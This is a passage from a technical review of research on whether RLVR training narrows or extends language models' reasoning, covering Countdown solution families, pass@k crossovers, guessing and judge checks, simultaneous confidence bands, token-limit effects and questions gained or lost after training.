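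One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how a later decision can lead to a corrected answer. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy an equation. The solutions form two families, with 51 and 67 pairs. The base model failed in all 16 attempts. In one hybrid response, after the text had reached 51 + 67 = 118, the base model's most likely next token would have opened a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The text that followed, mostly in the base model's words, included a check for overlap. The check showed that one pair belongs to both families, and the response gave the correct answer, 117.

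When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, wherever it was among the base model's top five candidates, pass@1 fell to 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Yet the trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response, so the word's benefit seems to depend on using it when there is something to check. In any case, when the hybrid solved problems that the base model never solved, most replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

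The hybrid also kept some of the variety that training had removed. Across 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 distinct openings on average, the hybrid 9.7 and the trained model 3.2. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. Only its lead over the trained model is statistically significant. Choosing the base or trained model at random for each whole response gave only 61.45%. The trained model's useful decisions can therefore be partly separated from its loss of variety.

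These comparisons give each method the same number of attempts, but the hybrid needs far more computation because it runs both models at every step. It is a way to study what training changed, not a practical replacement for the trained model. The same study also tested sharpening the base model's own distribution without further training, which did not reproduce the gain on AIME.

### Starting a solution and completing it

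A model may stop producing a valid solution because it no longer starts it, or because it starts it and then makes a mistake. On most problems nobody can tell which, because there is no full list of valid solutions. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown because a program can list all of its valid solutions. Each problem gives a target and three or four numbers, and the solver must reach the target using each number once and any of the four arithmetic operations.

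Zhou and Li group the solutions into families by their first number and first operation. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 open with "4 ×" and belong to the same family. Other families for this problem open with "5 −", "7 ×" or "9 −". Their 150 test problems have about 2.5 families each. The chance of solving a problem through a given family is

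P(solve through the family) = P(open with it) × P(complete it | opened with it)

The first factor is access and the second is execution. A model that solves a problem by opening with "4 ×" in 1% of attempts may open that way 50% of the time and then succeed in 2% of those attempts, or open that way 2% of the time and then succeed in 50% of them. Supplying the opening would help much only in the second case.

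Zhou and Li studied two training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO themselves, and they evaluated public checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from someone else's GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They sampled 320 responses per problem.

| Run and training step | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
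| PPO, step 25 | 0.005 | 0.218 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 75 | 0.129 | 0.482 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.633 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.570 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Zhou and Li measure the narrowing in the PPO run starting at step 50, because fewer than 3% of the base model's responses were in a valid format. Early training taught the format, so every measure in the table rose at first. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285, while solution coverage fell by two thirds. Zhou and Li describe this rise in pass@1 as "more than fiftyfold", but it is about 5.6-fold. A fiftyfold rise would fit a measurement starting at step 25.

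The final model's coverage is no lower than the base model's, but the table shows that the model lost variety it had partway through training. The table cannot show how many solutions the base model would have found if it had followed the format.

Some of the decline comes from problems that the model stopped solving. Of the 91 problems solved at step 50, the final model missed 33, even with 2,048 responses per problem. It never gave a readable answer to any of these 33 in the main test, so formatting failures may be part of the cause. On the other 58 problems, which the final model still solved, pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737, while solution coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286.

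To locate the loss, Zhou and Li took valid solutions from their solver and measured the probability the model gave them at steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run. In the text before the first operation, the log-probability fell by 4.50 per token, which makes each token about 90 times less likely. In the rest of the solution, it fell by only 0.28 per token, a factor of about 1.3. The GRPO run showed the same pattern, with falls of 8.08 and 0.71.

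They then supplied the openings by restating the problem in a prompt that ended with words such as "Let me try: 4 *", which the model had to continue. At step 275 of the PPO run, supplying the opening raised the rate of valid solutions in the chosen family from 0.018 to 0.212. In the last GRPO checkpoint, it raised the rate from 0.104 to 0.188.

Part of this increase is automatic, because the model no longer has to choose the opening. A fairer baseline is 0.070, the share of all possible continuations from the opening that reach the target. The PPO model did three times better than that, so it could still complete many of the solutions it no longer started. But on the problems with four numbers, it succeeded in only 4.9% of attempts, against a reference of 1.3%. In the GRPO run, supplying an opening also lowered the rate of valid solutions of any kind from 0.434 to 0.354, because it often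 steered the model away from its usual route.

Execution improved during training even as the model's access to different openings narrowed. With the same openings supplied, the PPO model's completion rate was 0.107 higher at step 275 than at step 50. Zhou and Li attribute about two thirds of the change in the chance of solving a problem to better execution and one third to changes in which openings the model used. Liu's model leaves out this improvement in execution.

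After training, a model is more likely to complete a family it no longer opens if that family was once common. Zhou and Li found 28 families that the model opened at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never opened in 320 responses at step 275. When given the opening, the final model completed them 52.9% of the time, about as often as at step 50. In a broader set of 276 families that the final model never opened, the rate was 8.7%.

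### Recovering lost openings

The final model could still complete many of these solutions, so Zhou and Li compared several methods for getting it to start them again, on 100 problems with 64 responses per problem.

| Method | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPO model at step 275 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Ask for a different valid method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
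| Blend some weights with those from step 50 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Draw half the responses from the step-50 model | 0.161 | 0.211 |

The blend replaced the weights in layers 20 to 28 with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. It raised coverage by 37%, and the small rise in pass@1 could be due to chance. Drawing half the responses from the earlier model produced more solutions but lost much of the accuracy. Both methods require a saved earlier checkpoint.

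One of Zhou and Li's tests suggests that changes to sampling can recover lost openings, although they conclude that changes to prompts and sampling cannot. At temperature 2.0, with a filter that removed tokens less than 5% as likely as the most likely one, coverage rose from 0.108 under the ordinary settings to 0.194, while pass@1 fell from 0.284 to 0.238. This test used 320 responses per problem, so its coverage is not directly comparable with the blend's, but the relative gain was larger.

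Another approach divided the attempts evenly among all the openings that lead to a solution. For the same number of tokens, this raised coverage by 0.077 over ordinary sampling at step 275 and made no difference at step 50. But the solver had to identify those openings first, and a user facing a new problem would not know them.

Supervised fine-tuning kept far more variety than GRPO. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the starting model of the GRPO series, on up to four solutions per problem. The fine-tuned model had a solution coverage of 0.709, compared with 0.268 for the last GRPO checkpoint, but its pass@1 was lower, at 0.333 compared with 0.429. When they continued training it with GRPO, the entropy of its responses still fell to a very low level, so starting with more variety did not prevent the narrowing.

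Ordinary mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so for these Zhou and Li used the first calculation in a response as a stand-in for the opening. In one problem, a baker's final count of cookies is known and the task is to find last year's number. Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from the final count in 10 of 64 responses. Its SimpleRL version never did, and set up the same kind of equation in 53 responses. Across six benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 41% in the 14-billion-parameter one.

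The trained 7-billion-parameter model could usually still finish solutions that it no longer started on its own. When given first calculations that only the base model had used, it reached the right answer 85% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 71% of the time on MATH-500.

Olmo-3's RLVR stage narrowed the first calculation much less. Pass@1 rose from 0.508 to 0.613 and pass@64 from 0.784 to 0.828, while the entropy fell by only 10%. Olmo-3 had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between responses. It also differs from the Qwen models in its data and training recipe, so it is unclear from the comparison which of these differences preserved the variety.

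## Whether the base model overtakes the trained model with more samples

A trained model that uses fewer approaches can still solve every problem if the approaches it keeps are enough. Pass@k curves test this by measuring the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model solves more problems than its trained version when both get many attempts, training has removed more problems from the set the model can solve than it has added. Researchers have reported many such crossovers, but lucky guesses, small tests and limits on response length can all distort the curves. The best-supported crossovers are small and depend on a few problems where the trained model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

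### The published crossovers

Yue and colleagues made the most influential comparison. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, along with trained versions that other groups had released. The six mathematics test sets ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and each response could run to 16,384 tokens. They also compared models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. The prompts contained none of the worked examples that would have helped the base models.

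The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. DAPO and Oat-Zero, two models known for strong AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but ended behind them. The curves for the programming and picture problems were similar.

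Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and tested it at several stages of training on 821 held-out competition problems and MATH-500.

| Training step | Pass@1, held-out (%) | Pass@256, held-out (%) | Pass@1, MATH-500 (%) | Pass@256, MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
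| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. At step 150, the trained model still scored higher than the base model on MATH-500 with 256 attempts. The versions trained with the other five algorithms did too, scoring between 96.4% and 97.4%. Whether the curves cross within a given number of attempts therefore depends on the test and on when training stops.

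Lower variety in sampling only partly explains why the trained model falls behind the base model at large k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. Sampling 32 responses per training problem instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128.

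### From the curves to a claim about ability

Yue and colleagues infer from these results that current RLVR does not produce new ways of reasoning, and that the base model's abilities set an upper bound on the trained model's. They support this by comparing which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a run of about 50 programming problems, another trained model failed four that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not.

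They also measured how likely the trained model's responses were under the base model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The trained model's responses had perplexities as low as those of the base model's more typical responses. But this test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a single unlikely token that decides the answer. In a 1,000-token response, a token with a probability of 0.0001 under the base model raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

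Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's responses, gave a different result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses stayed well above its base model along the whole curve. A model of this size can therefore gain coverage by learning from a stronger model's solutions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the distilled model also had much better material to learn from.

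A crossover supports a limit on the trained model's ability only if the base model's correct answers come from sound reasoning, the crossing is not an accident of sampling, and both models have enough room to finish their responses. Even then, it shows only the net change. A trained model can solve some problems that the base model never solves and still fall behind because it has lost more, so a crossover alone cannot establish an upper bound. In a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues described the result more cautiously, as a limit of current RLVR "in the open-source community". They also reported that a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a near-frontier model trained purely with RLVR, showed the same pattern.

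### Lucky answers

Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A solver that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models may therefore catch up with trained models partly by luck when each problem is sampled many times.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from sound reasoning by reading the correct responses to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, there were 25 such problems for each model, and at least one response was sound on 24 of them for the base model and 23 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the same was true of five out of six problems for the base model and four out of six for the trained model. They also removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same.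 The results suggest that many of the successes that appear only after many samples do come from sound reasoning, but the AIME sample is tiny.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain of thought several times. The researchers reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of these judgements to be favourable.

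With ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its DAPO-trained version and passed it, as in the earlier study. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. Training made less difference on MATH-500 and the contest set AMC23, because the base model could solve most of those problems with correct reasoning given enough attempts.

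These results depend on the judge, which might more readily accept responses written in the style of a reasoning model. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by reading cases in which the base model sometimes answered correctly but the judge never approved its reasoning, and they agreed with the judge's objections. They say they could not check the full set by hand.

Lucky answers cannot explain the crossover on every benchmark. On Minerva, where many answers are expressions that are hard to guess, the trained model showed no improvement over the base model even when the judge checked the reasoning. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva contains many physics problems. The mismatch may explain why training did not help, but it does not cast doubt on the base model's successes on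 Minerva.

Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, because a response has to pass software tests. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it started from, on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The trained model stayed ahead on most versions with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1, trained by another group, also kept its lead on the one version it was tested on. Yue and colleagues had found that the base model did overtake the trained one with other programming models, so whether this happens depends on the model and its training, not just on the subject.

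Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let c be the probability of sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is μ = cα + (1 − c)β. With large groups, the expected GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

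where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. As long as α is greater than β, sound reasoning becomes more likely on average. With c = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the two advantages are about +2.24 and −0.25.

This improvement can stop early, because once the model answers a problem correctly every time, training no longer corrects the remaining errors in its reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training for 400 steps, the model answered many training problems correctly nearly every time. On those problems, the median share of correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 70%.

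### Small tests and separate error bars

Chance can also produce a crossover. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma reports that training Qwen3-14B lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that RLVR sharpens a model without expanding what it can solve. The test had 30 problems, so the trained model solved 19 where the base model solved 20. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64, so repeating the test could easily change the number solved by one. Verma notes that 30 problems cannot give a tight estimate, but calls the result decisive for the models involved, and he cancelled a longer training run because of it.

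Other small tests gave mixed results. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026), ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 on AIME 2024 by 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and raised it by the same amount for Qwen3-8B. Each change amounts to four problems out of 30. A Llama model's 18.2-point fall on MATH-500 is harder to attribute to chance because it represents about 91 problems.

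Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, provides a statistical test for the whole curve. It uses the difference

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

with both models answering the same problems. A crossover means that D(k) is positive at some k and negative at a larger one. Researchers usually look for this by eye, or draw a separate 95% error bar at each k.

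Error bars computed separately at each number of samples, k, cannot establish that the base model overtakes the trained model. Each has a 5% chance of missing the true difference between the models, so the chance that at least one misses is higher, and anyone who searches the whole curve for a point where the trained model is behind may find one by accident. A long run of such points is not many independent pieces of evidence, because nearby estimates reuse the same responses. An unlucky sample that puts the trained model behind at k = 100 will usually put it behind at k = 101 too.

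Yang's method builds one band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Let d_i(k) be the estimated difference on problem i, and D̂(k) the average over all m problems. The method draws one random number g_i for each problem from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes

simulated error at k = (1/m) Σ g_i (d_i(k) − D̂(k))

Each problem keeps the same random number at every k, so the simulated errors at neighbouring values of k are correlated, as the real ones are. The method divides each simulated error by the standard error at that k and records the largest absolute value across all k. It repeats this 4,000 times and sets c to the value that 5% of these maxima exceed. The band is D̂(k) plus or minus c standard errors. In one comparison c was about 2.55, whereas separate 95% error bars would use 1.96.

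The data support a crossover only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k. A standard correction that treats each k as a separate test would be too strict. In one simulation with a real loss, it detected the loss 11% of the time, compared with 22% for Yang's method.

### How token limits change the result

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Base models often write longer or less focused responses than their trained versions, so a low limit can lower their scores more. Yang tested this with DeepScaleR-1.5B, which a research group made by training a small distilled model with RLVR. Both models answered the same 1,000 problems under three token limits.

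| Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | D(1), in points | D at largest k, in points | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | No |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | No |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Yes |

At the 8k limit, more than half of the trained model's lead on a single attempt came from the base model's responses being cut off. These cutoffs also hid the point at which the base model overtakes the trained model with more samples. A low limit can also put trained models at a disadvantage. On programming problems with a 2k limit, DeepScaleR-1.5B and a second trained model, ProRL-1.5B, reached the limit in 61% to 82% of their responses, compared with 50% for the base model. Both scored below the base model at every k up to 64. With an 8k limit, the results did not establish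 that either did worse than the base model.

### Retesting the released models

Yang applied the test to nine released models on MATH-500 and 500 problems from DeepScaleR's training data, with limits of 3k to 16k tokens. Four of the nine were SimpleRL models that Yue and colleagues had analysed. All four curves crossed, at values of k between 25 and 74, but only the one for Qwen2.5-7B met the criterion. Its band fell below zero only from k = 114 onwards, by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the result did not hold after correction for testing several models.

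Under the 16k limit, the base models also overtook DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B, but without meeting the criterion. The other three trained models stayed ahead of their base models at every k up to 128. For two of them, the lead means little because their shared base model failed to finish 78% of its responses. Raising the limit barely helped, so the base model had trouble stopping at all.

A crossover may be real even if the test does not support it. With 1,000 problems and 256 responses to each, Yang estimates that the test had only a 21% chance of detecting the loss that ProRL-1.5B appeared to have. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 8,000 problems. The SimpleRL versions of the three larger Qwen models all ended about 2 points behind at k = 128, which is consistent with a small loss. Yang also did not retest the 9-point lead on Minerva.

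Adding problems helps much more than adding responses per problem, because the true difference between the models varies from problem to problem, and more responses to the same problems can't average out that variation. Yang estimates that 4,000 problems with 128 responses from each model would give an 88% chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss to the base model. Using 1,000 problems with 512 responses from each model would require the same total of about a million responses but give only a 49% chance.

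For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, and finalized the analysis plan before sampling. Each model generated 128 responses per problem, with a 32k-token limit.

| Trained model | D(1), in points | D(128), in points | Supported crossover | Where the loss begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes | k = 11 to 61 |
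| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes | k = 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No | – |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No | – |

The smaller base model still hit the length limit in 7.8% of its responses, compared with at most 0.7% for the two models trained from it. Raising the base model's limit could only increase the trained models' losses at large k. DeepScaleR's lead at small k was also robust, and the crossover remained supported even when Yang assumed that up to 83% of the base model's failed, cut-off responses would have been correct if completed.

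The evidence did not support a loss for either 7-billion-parameter model, which agrees with Wen and colleagues' programming results for the same two model families. Model size may not explain the difference from the other two models, since the four also differ in training data and recipes.

### Problems locked onto a wrong answer

Yang found that problems with the same success rate before training often have different success rates after it. This is evidence against one explanation for a crossover, that training makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder, because that explanation predicts similar success rates for such problems. The smaller base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL-1.5B, solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Sampling noise cannot explain the difference, because when Yang split the trained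 model's attempts into halves, the first problem had 53 successes out of 64 in one half and 52 in the other. All 20 comparisons that Yang ran showed this kind of spread.

This spread lowers pass@k because extra successes on one problem cannot make up for having none on another. Across these two problems, pass@1 rose from 0.11 to 0.41, while pass@128 fell from 1 to 0.5. If both problems had ended with a success rate of 0.41, the trained model would almost certainly have solved both within 128 samples.

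The plain exponential tilt cannot produce this spread, because it multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem. Yang shows that a spread appears if training also sharpens the base distribution by raising each response's probability to a power greater than 1. The outcome on each problem then depends on how concentrated its wrong responses are.

For example, suppose two problems each have a single correct response with probability 0.01. The first has one wrong response with probability 0.99, and the second has 99 wrong responses with probability 0.01 each. Squaring the probabilities and then applying the reward factor of 54.6 from the earlier example lowers the success rate on the first problem to about 0.005 and raises it on the second to about 0.36. A single highly probable wrong response can therefore outweigh the reward. Equally hard problems can also end up with different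 success rates because they share strategies with other problems, as in Liu's model.

Yang calls a problem locked if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B each had 33 locked problems out of 1,060, or 3.1%. Both crossovers disappear when these problems are removed, partly because of how D is calculated. At k = 128, D is the number of newly solved problems minus the number of locked ones, divided by the total. DeepScaleR had 12 newly solved problems, so D had to be positive there once the 33 locked ones were removed.

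Some problems may also count as locked only by chance. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 128 times in a row. The base model solved 27 problems exactly once. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of these, and ProRL never solved 44%, so chance could account for a large part of both figures. On the problems that the trained models did solve, the median success rate was seven times the base model's.

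Further sampling gives better evidence that locking is real. In an earlier test with a 16k limit, ProRL had 22 locked problems, and 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each. More than 99% of the responses to locked problems ended normally with a final answer, so they were not running out of space. The most common wrong answer to each locked problem made up 51% to 58% of responses in the 32k tests and 88% in the 16k test. On comparable problems that were not locked, it made up 32%. In half of the cases, the repeated answer was also the base model's most common mistake.

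Training did not lower success on hard problems as a whole. When Yang fitted a single curve relating success rates before and after ProRL's training, the curve implied that training lowered success on problems the base model solved less than about 4% of the time. When the fitted model allowed equally hard problems to have different outcomes, success on hard problems rose on average, though a more flexible fit still showed a slight average decline on the very hardest. Replacing the range of outcomes at each difficulty with its average removed ProRL's crossover, but only delayed DeepScaleR's from k = 23 to k = 51. The spread in outcomes therefore explains all of ProRL's crossover and part of DeepScaleR's.

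ProRL still tended towards the wrong answer on problems it had persistently failed, even when given the start of a correct solution. Yang took nine such competition problems and had ProRL continue from the base model's correct reasoning. With up to 128 tokens of that reasoning, every continuation failed. With 2,048 tokens, 2.3% succeeded, and with 4,096 tokens, 17.2% did. In Countdown, by contrast, Zhou and Li's trained model could often complete a solution once it had the opening.

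One of the locked problems requires a correction for overlapping regions. ProRL's reasoning identified the overlap but then returned to the simpler calculation and gave 89/125, the answer in 125 of its 128 responses. The correct answer is 179/250. The return to the simpler calculation began with "Wait", the same word that preceded a successful check for overlap in Zhang and colleagues' example.

### Controlled runs with up to 4,096 attempts

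Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the training method. Yang therefore trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems from one pool of 8,000. Four used GRPO for 100 updates, with different group sizes or a weaker KL penalty. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning on the 1,405 problems in the pool that came with reference solutions.

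Each model gave 256 responses to each of 3,000 new problems, then another 4,096 to each of the 700 hardest. The last two columns show the difference from the base model at k = 4,096.

| Training | First k behind the base model | Problems gained or lost | 95% band, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −10 | −1.0 to +0.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −17 | −1.2 to +0.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −16 | −1.2 to +0.1 |
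| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker penalty | 216 | −14 | −1.1 to +0.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | +24 | +0.2 to +1.4 |

All four GRPO curves fell below the base model's near k = 200 and stayed there, but the gaps were tiny. The crossover was supported only for the run with groups of eight, and by k = 4,096 the band for that run's difference from the base model also included zero. The fine-tuned model's lead over the base model was supported at every k. On a single attempt, that lead was about 12 points, compared with 23 for GRPO with groups of eight.

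The fine-tuned model also kept more variety in its answers than the GRPO models did. Over 256 attempts per problem, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers, the fine-tuned model 8.6, and the GRPO models between 4.0 and 4.4. In one problem, the correct answer is a probability bound guaranteed by Chebyshev's inequality. The base model gave this bound once in 256 attempts and more often used a normal approximation, which is wrong here. The fine-tuned model gave the correct bound 39 times. None of the four GRPO models ever gave it, and more than 80% of their responses used the approximation.

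Like distillation, this kind of fine-tuning gives the model solutions it did not have to find itself, so the comparison does not show that imitation is inherently better at preserving coverage. The GRPO runs were also short, with 17 to 30 times fewer updates than DeepScaleR or ProRL received.

Sampling 4,096 responses was necessary because 256 attempts cannot reliably distinguish a success rate of 0.001 from one of 0.00001, and only the first is likely to produce a success in 4,096 attempts. Yang fitted statistical models to the first 256 responses. They predicted a gain at k = 4,096 for GRPO with groups of four and a loss for fine-tuning, but the opposite happened in both cases.

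A comparison that stops at a small k can also miss a crossover. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model raised both. The starting model matters, but a gain at k = 32 does not rule out a loss at larger k. Yang's GRPO models were also still ahead at k = 32.

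## Whether training adds solutions the base model lacked

A pass@k curve shows only the net change in problems solved, so a trained model that scores below its base model may still solve some problems the base model could not. How often this happens depends on the definition of "could not".

### Three meanings of "new"

Calling a solution new only if the base model could never have written it sets too strict a standard. Even a language model with random weights assigns some probability to every possible response, including every correct proof, so by this standard neither RLVR nor pretraining could add anything new.

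In a more practical sense, a solution is new if the base model does not find it within a realistic number of samples, so the answer depends on how many samples count as realistic. After n failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the base model's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
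| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

Studies of this question have used from 8 to 16,384 attempts per problem, so a problem that counts as unsolvable in one study may count as fairly easy in another.

A solution can also be new because it combines steps that the base model can carry out individually but does not put together. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that this matters for long problems because the chance of getting every step right falls exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 1.6 million attempts, so RLVR on that problem would almost never see a success. But the same model solves a five-step problem 17% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on short problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will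 solve the 40-step problem about once in eight attempts, without having learned any new steps.

### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues have revised *The Invisible Leash* since 2025. The current version no longer relies on the argument from zero probabilities, and its main result is now a count of questions. It also shows that the exponential tilt can raise entropy as well as lower it.

The base and trained models attempted the same questions, and a model counted as solving a question if it succeeded at least once. Each model had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics, and 1,024 or 2,048 in science, programming, logic and factual knowledge. Retention is the share of the base model's solved questions that the trained model also solved. The last column gives the share of the trained model's solved questions that the base model did not solve.

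| Trained model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved | Retention | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 0.94 | 1.5% |
| ProRL-1.5B v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 0.93 | 2.0% |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 0.98 | 1.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 0.97 | 1.0% |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 0.99 | 0.3% |
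| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 0.99 | 0.6% |

Every trained model still solved nearly all the questions its base model had solved, but lost more than it gained. The share of newly solved questions is small partly because the base models already solved most questions. ProRL v2 solved 48 of the 841 questions its base model had missed (5.7%) and missed 175 of the 2,563 its base model had solved (6.8%). Better reasoning would also help little on some of the missed questions. Of the 805 questions that neither ProRL v1 nor its base model solved, 329 came from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

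A model solves some questions only about once in the allowed number of attempts, so whether they count as solved depends on luck. If training changed nothing, luck would produce similar numbers of gains and losses. Luck could therefore explain Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses, but it cannot easily explain why ProRL lost about four times as many questions as it gained. Lucky guesses are a more serious problem, because any question that the base model guesses correctly and the trained model fails to solve counts as a loss.

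In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, an RLVR method, and allowed 256 attempts per question. On Minerva, the fine-tuned model solved 28 questions that the base model had missed and missed 18 that it had solved. The DAPO model gained 12 and lost 34. Fine-tuning did not reduce total coverage on any of the six mathematics tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. The base model therefore had room to improve on these tests, but RLVR did not produce that improvement.

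Gains tend to come early in training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when a trillion-parameter model was trained with RLVR, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. In one of Wu and colleagues' runs, the gains on a set of olympiad problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the losses rose from 22 to 61. An early rise may partly reflect a model learning the answer format, as in Zhou and Li's Countdown run.

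### ProRL and the Reasoning Gym tasks

The best-known evidence that training can add solutions comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for far longer than usual, with version 2 reaching 3,000 steps. To keep the model exploring, they loosened the clipping, kept a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model. They reported that the trained model could solve tasks on which its base model did poorly, many of them from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Four of ProRL's developers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, which retested ProRL v1 on these puzzles with many more attempts.

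| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts | Base, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
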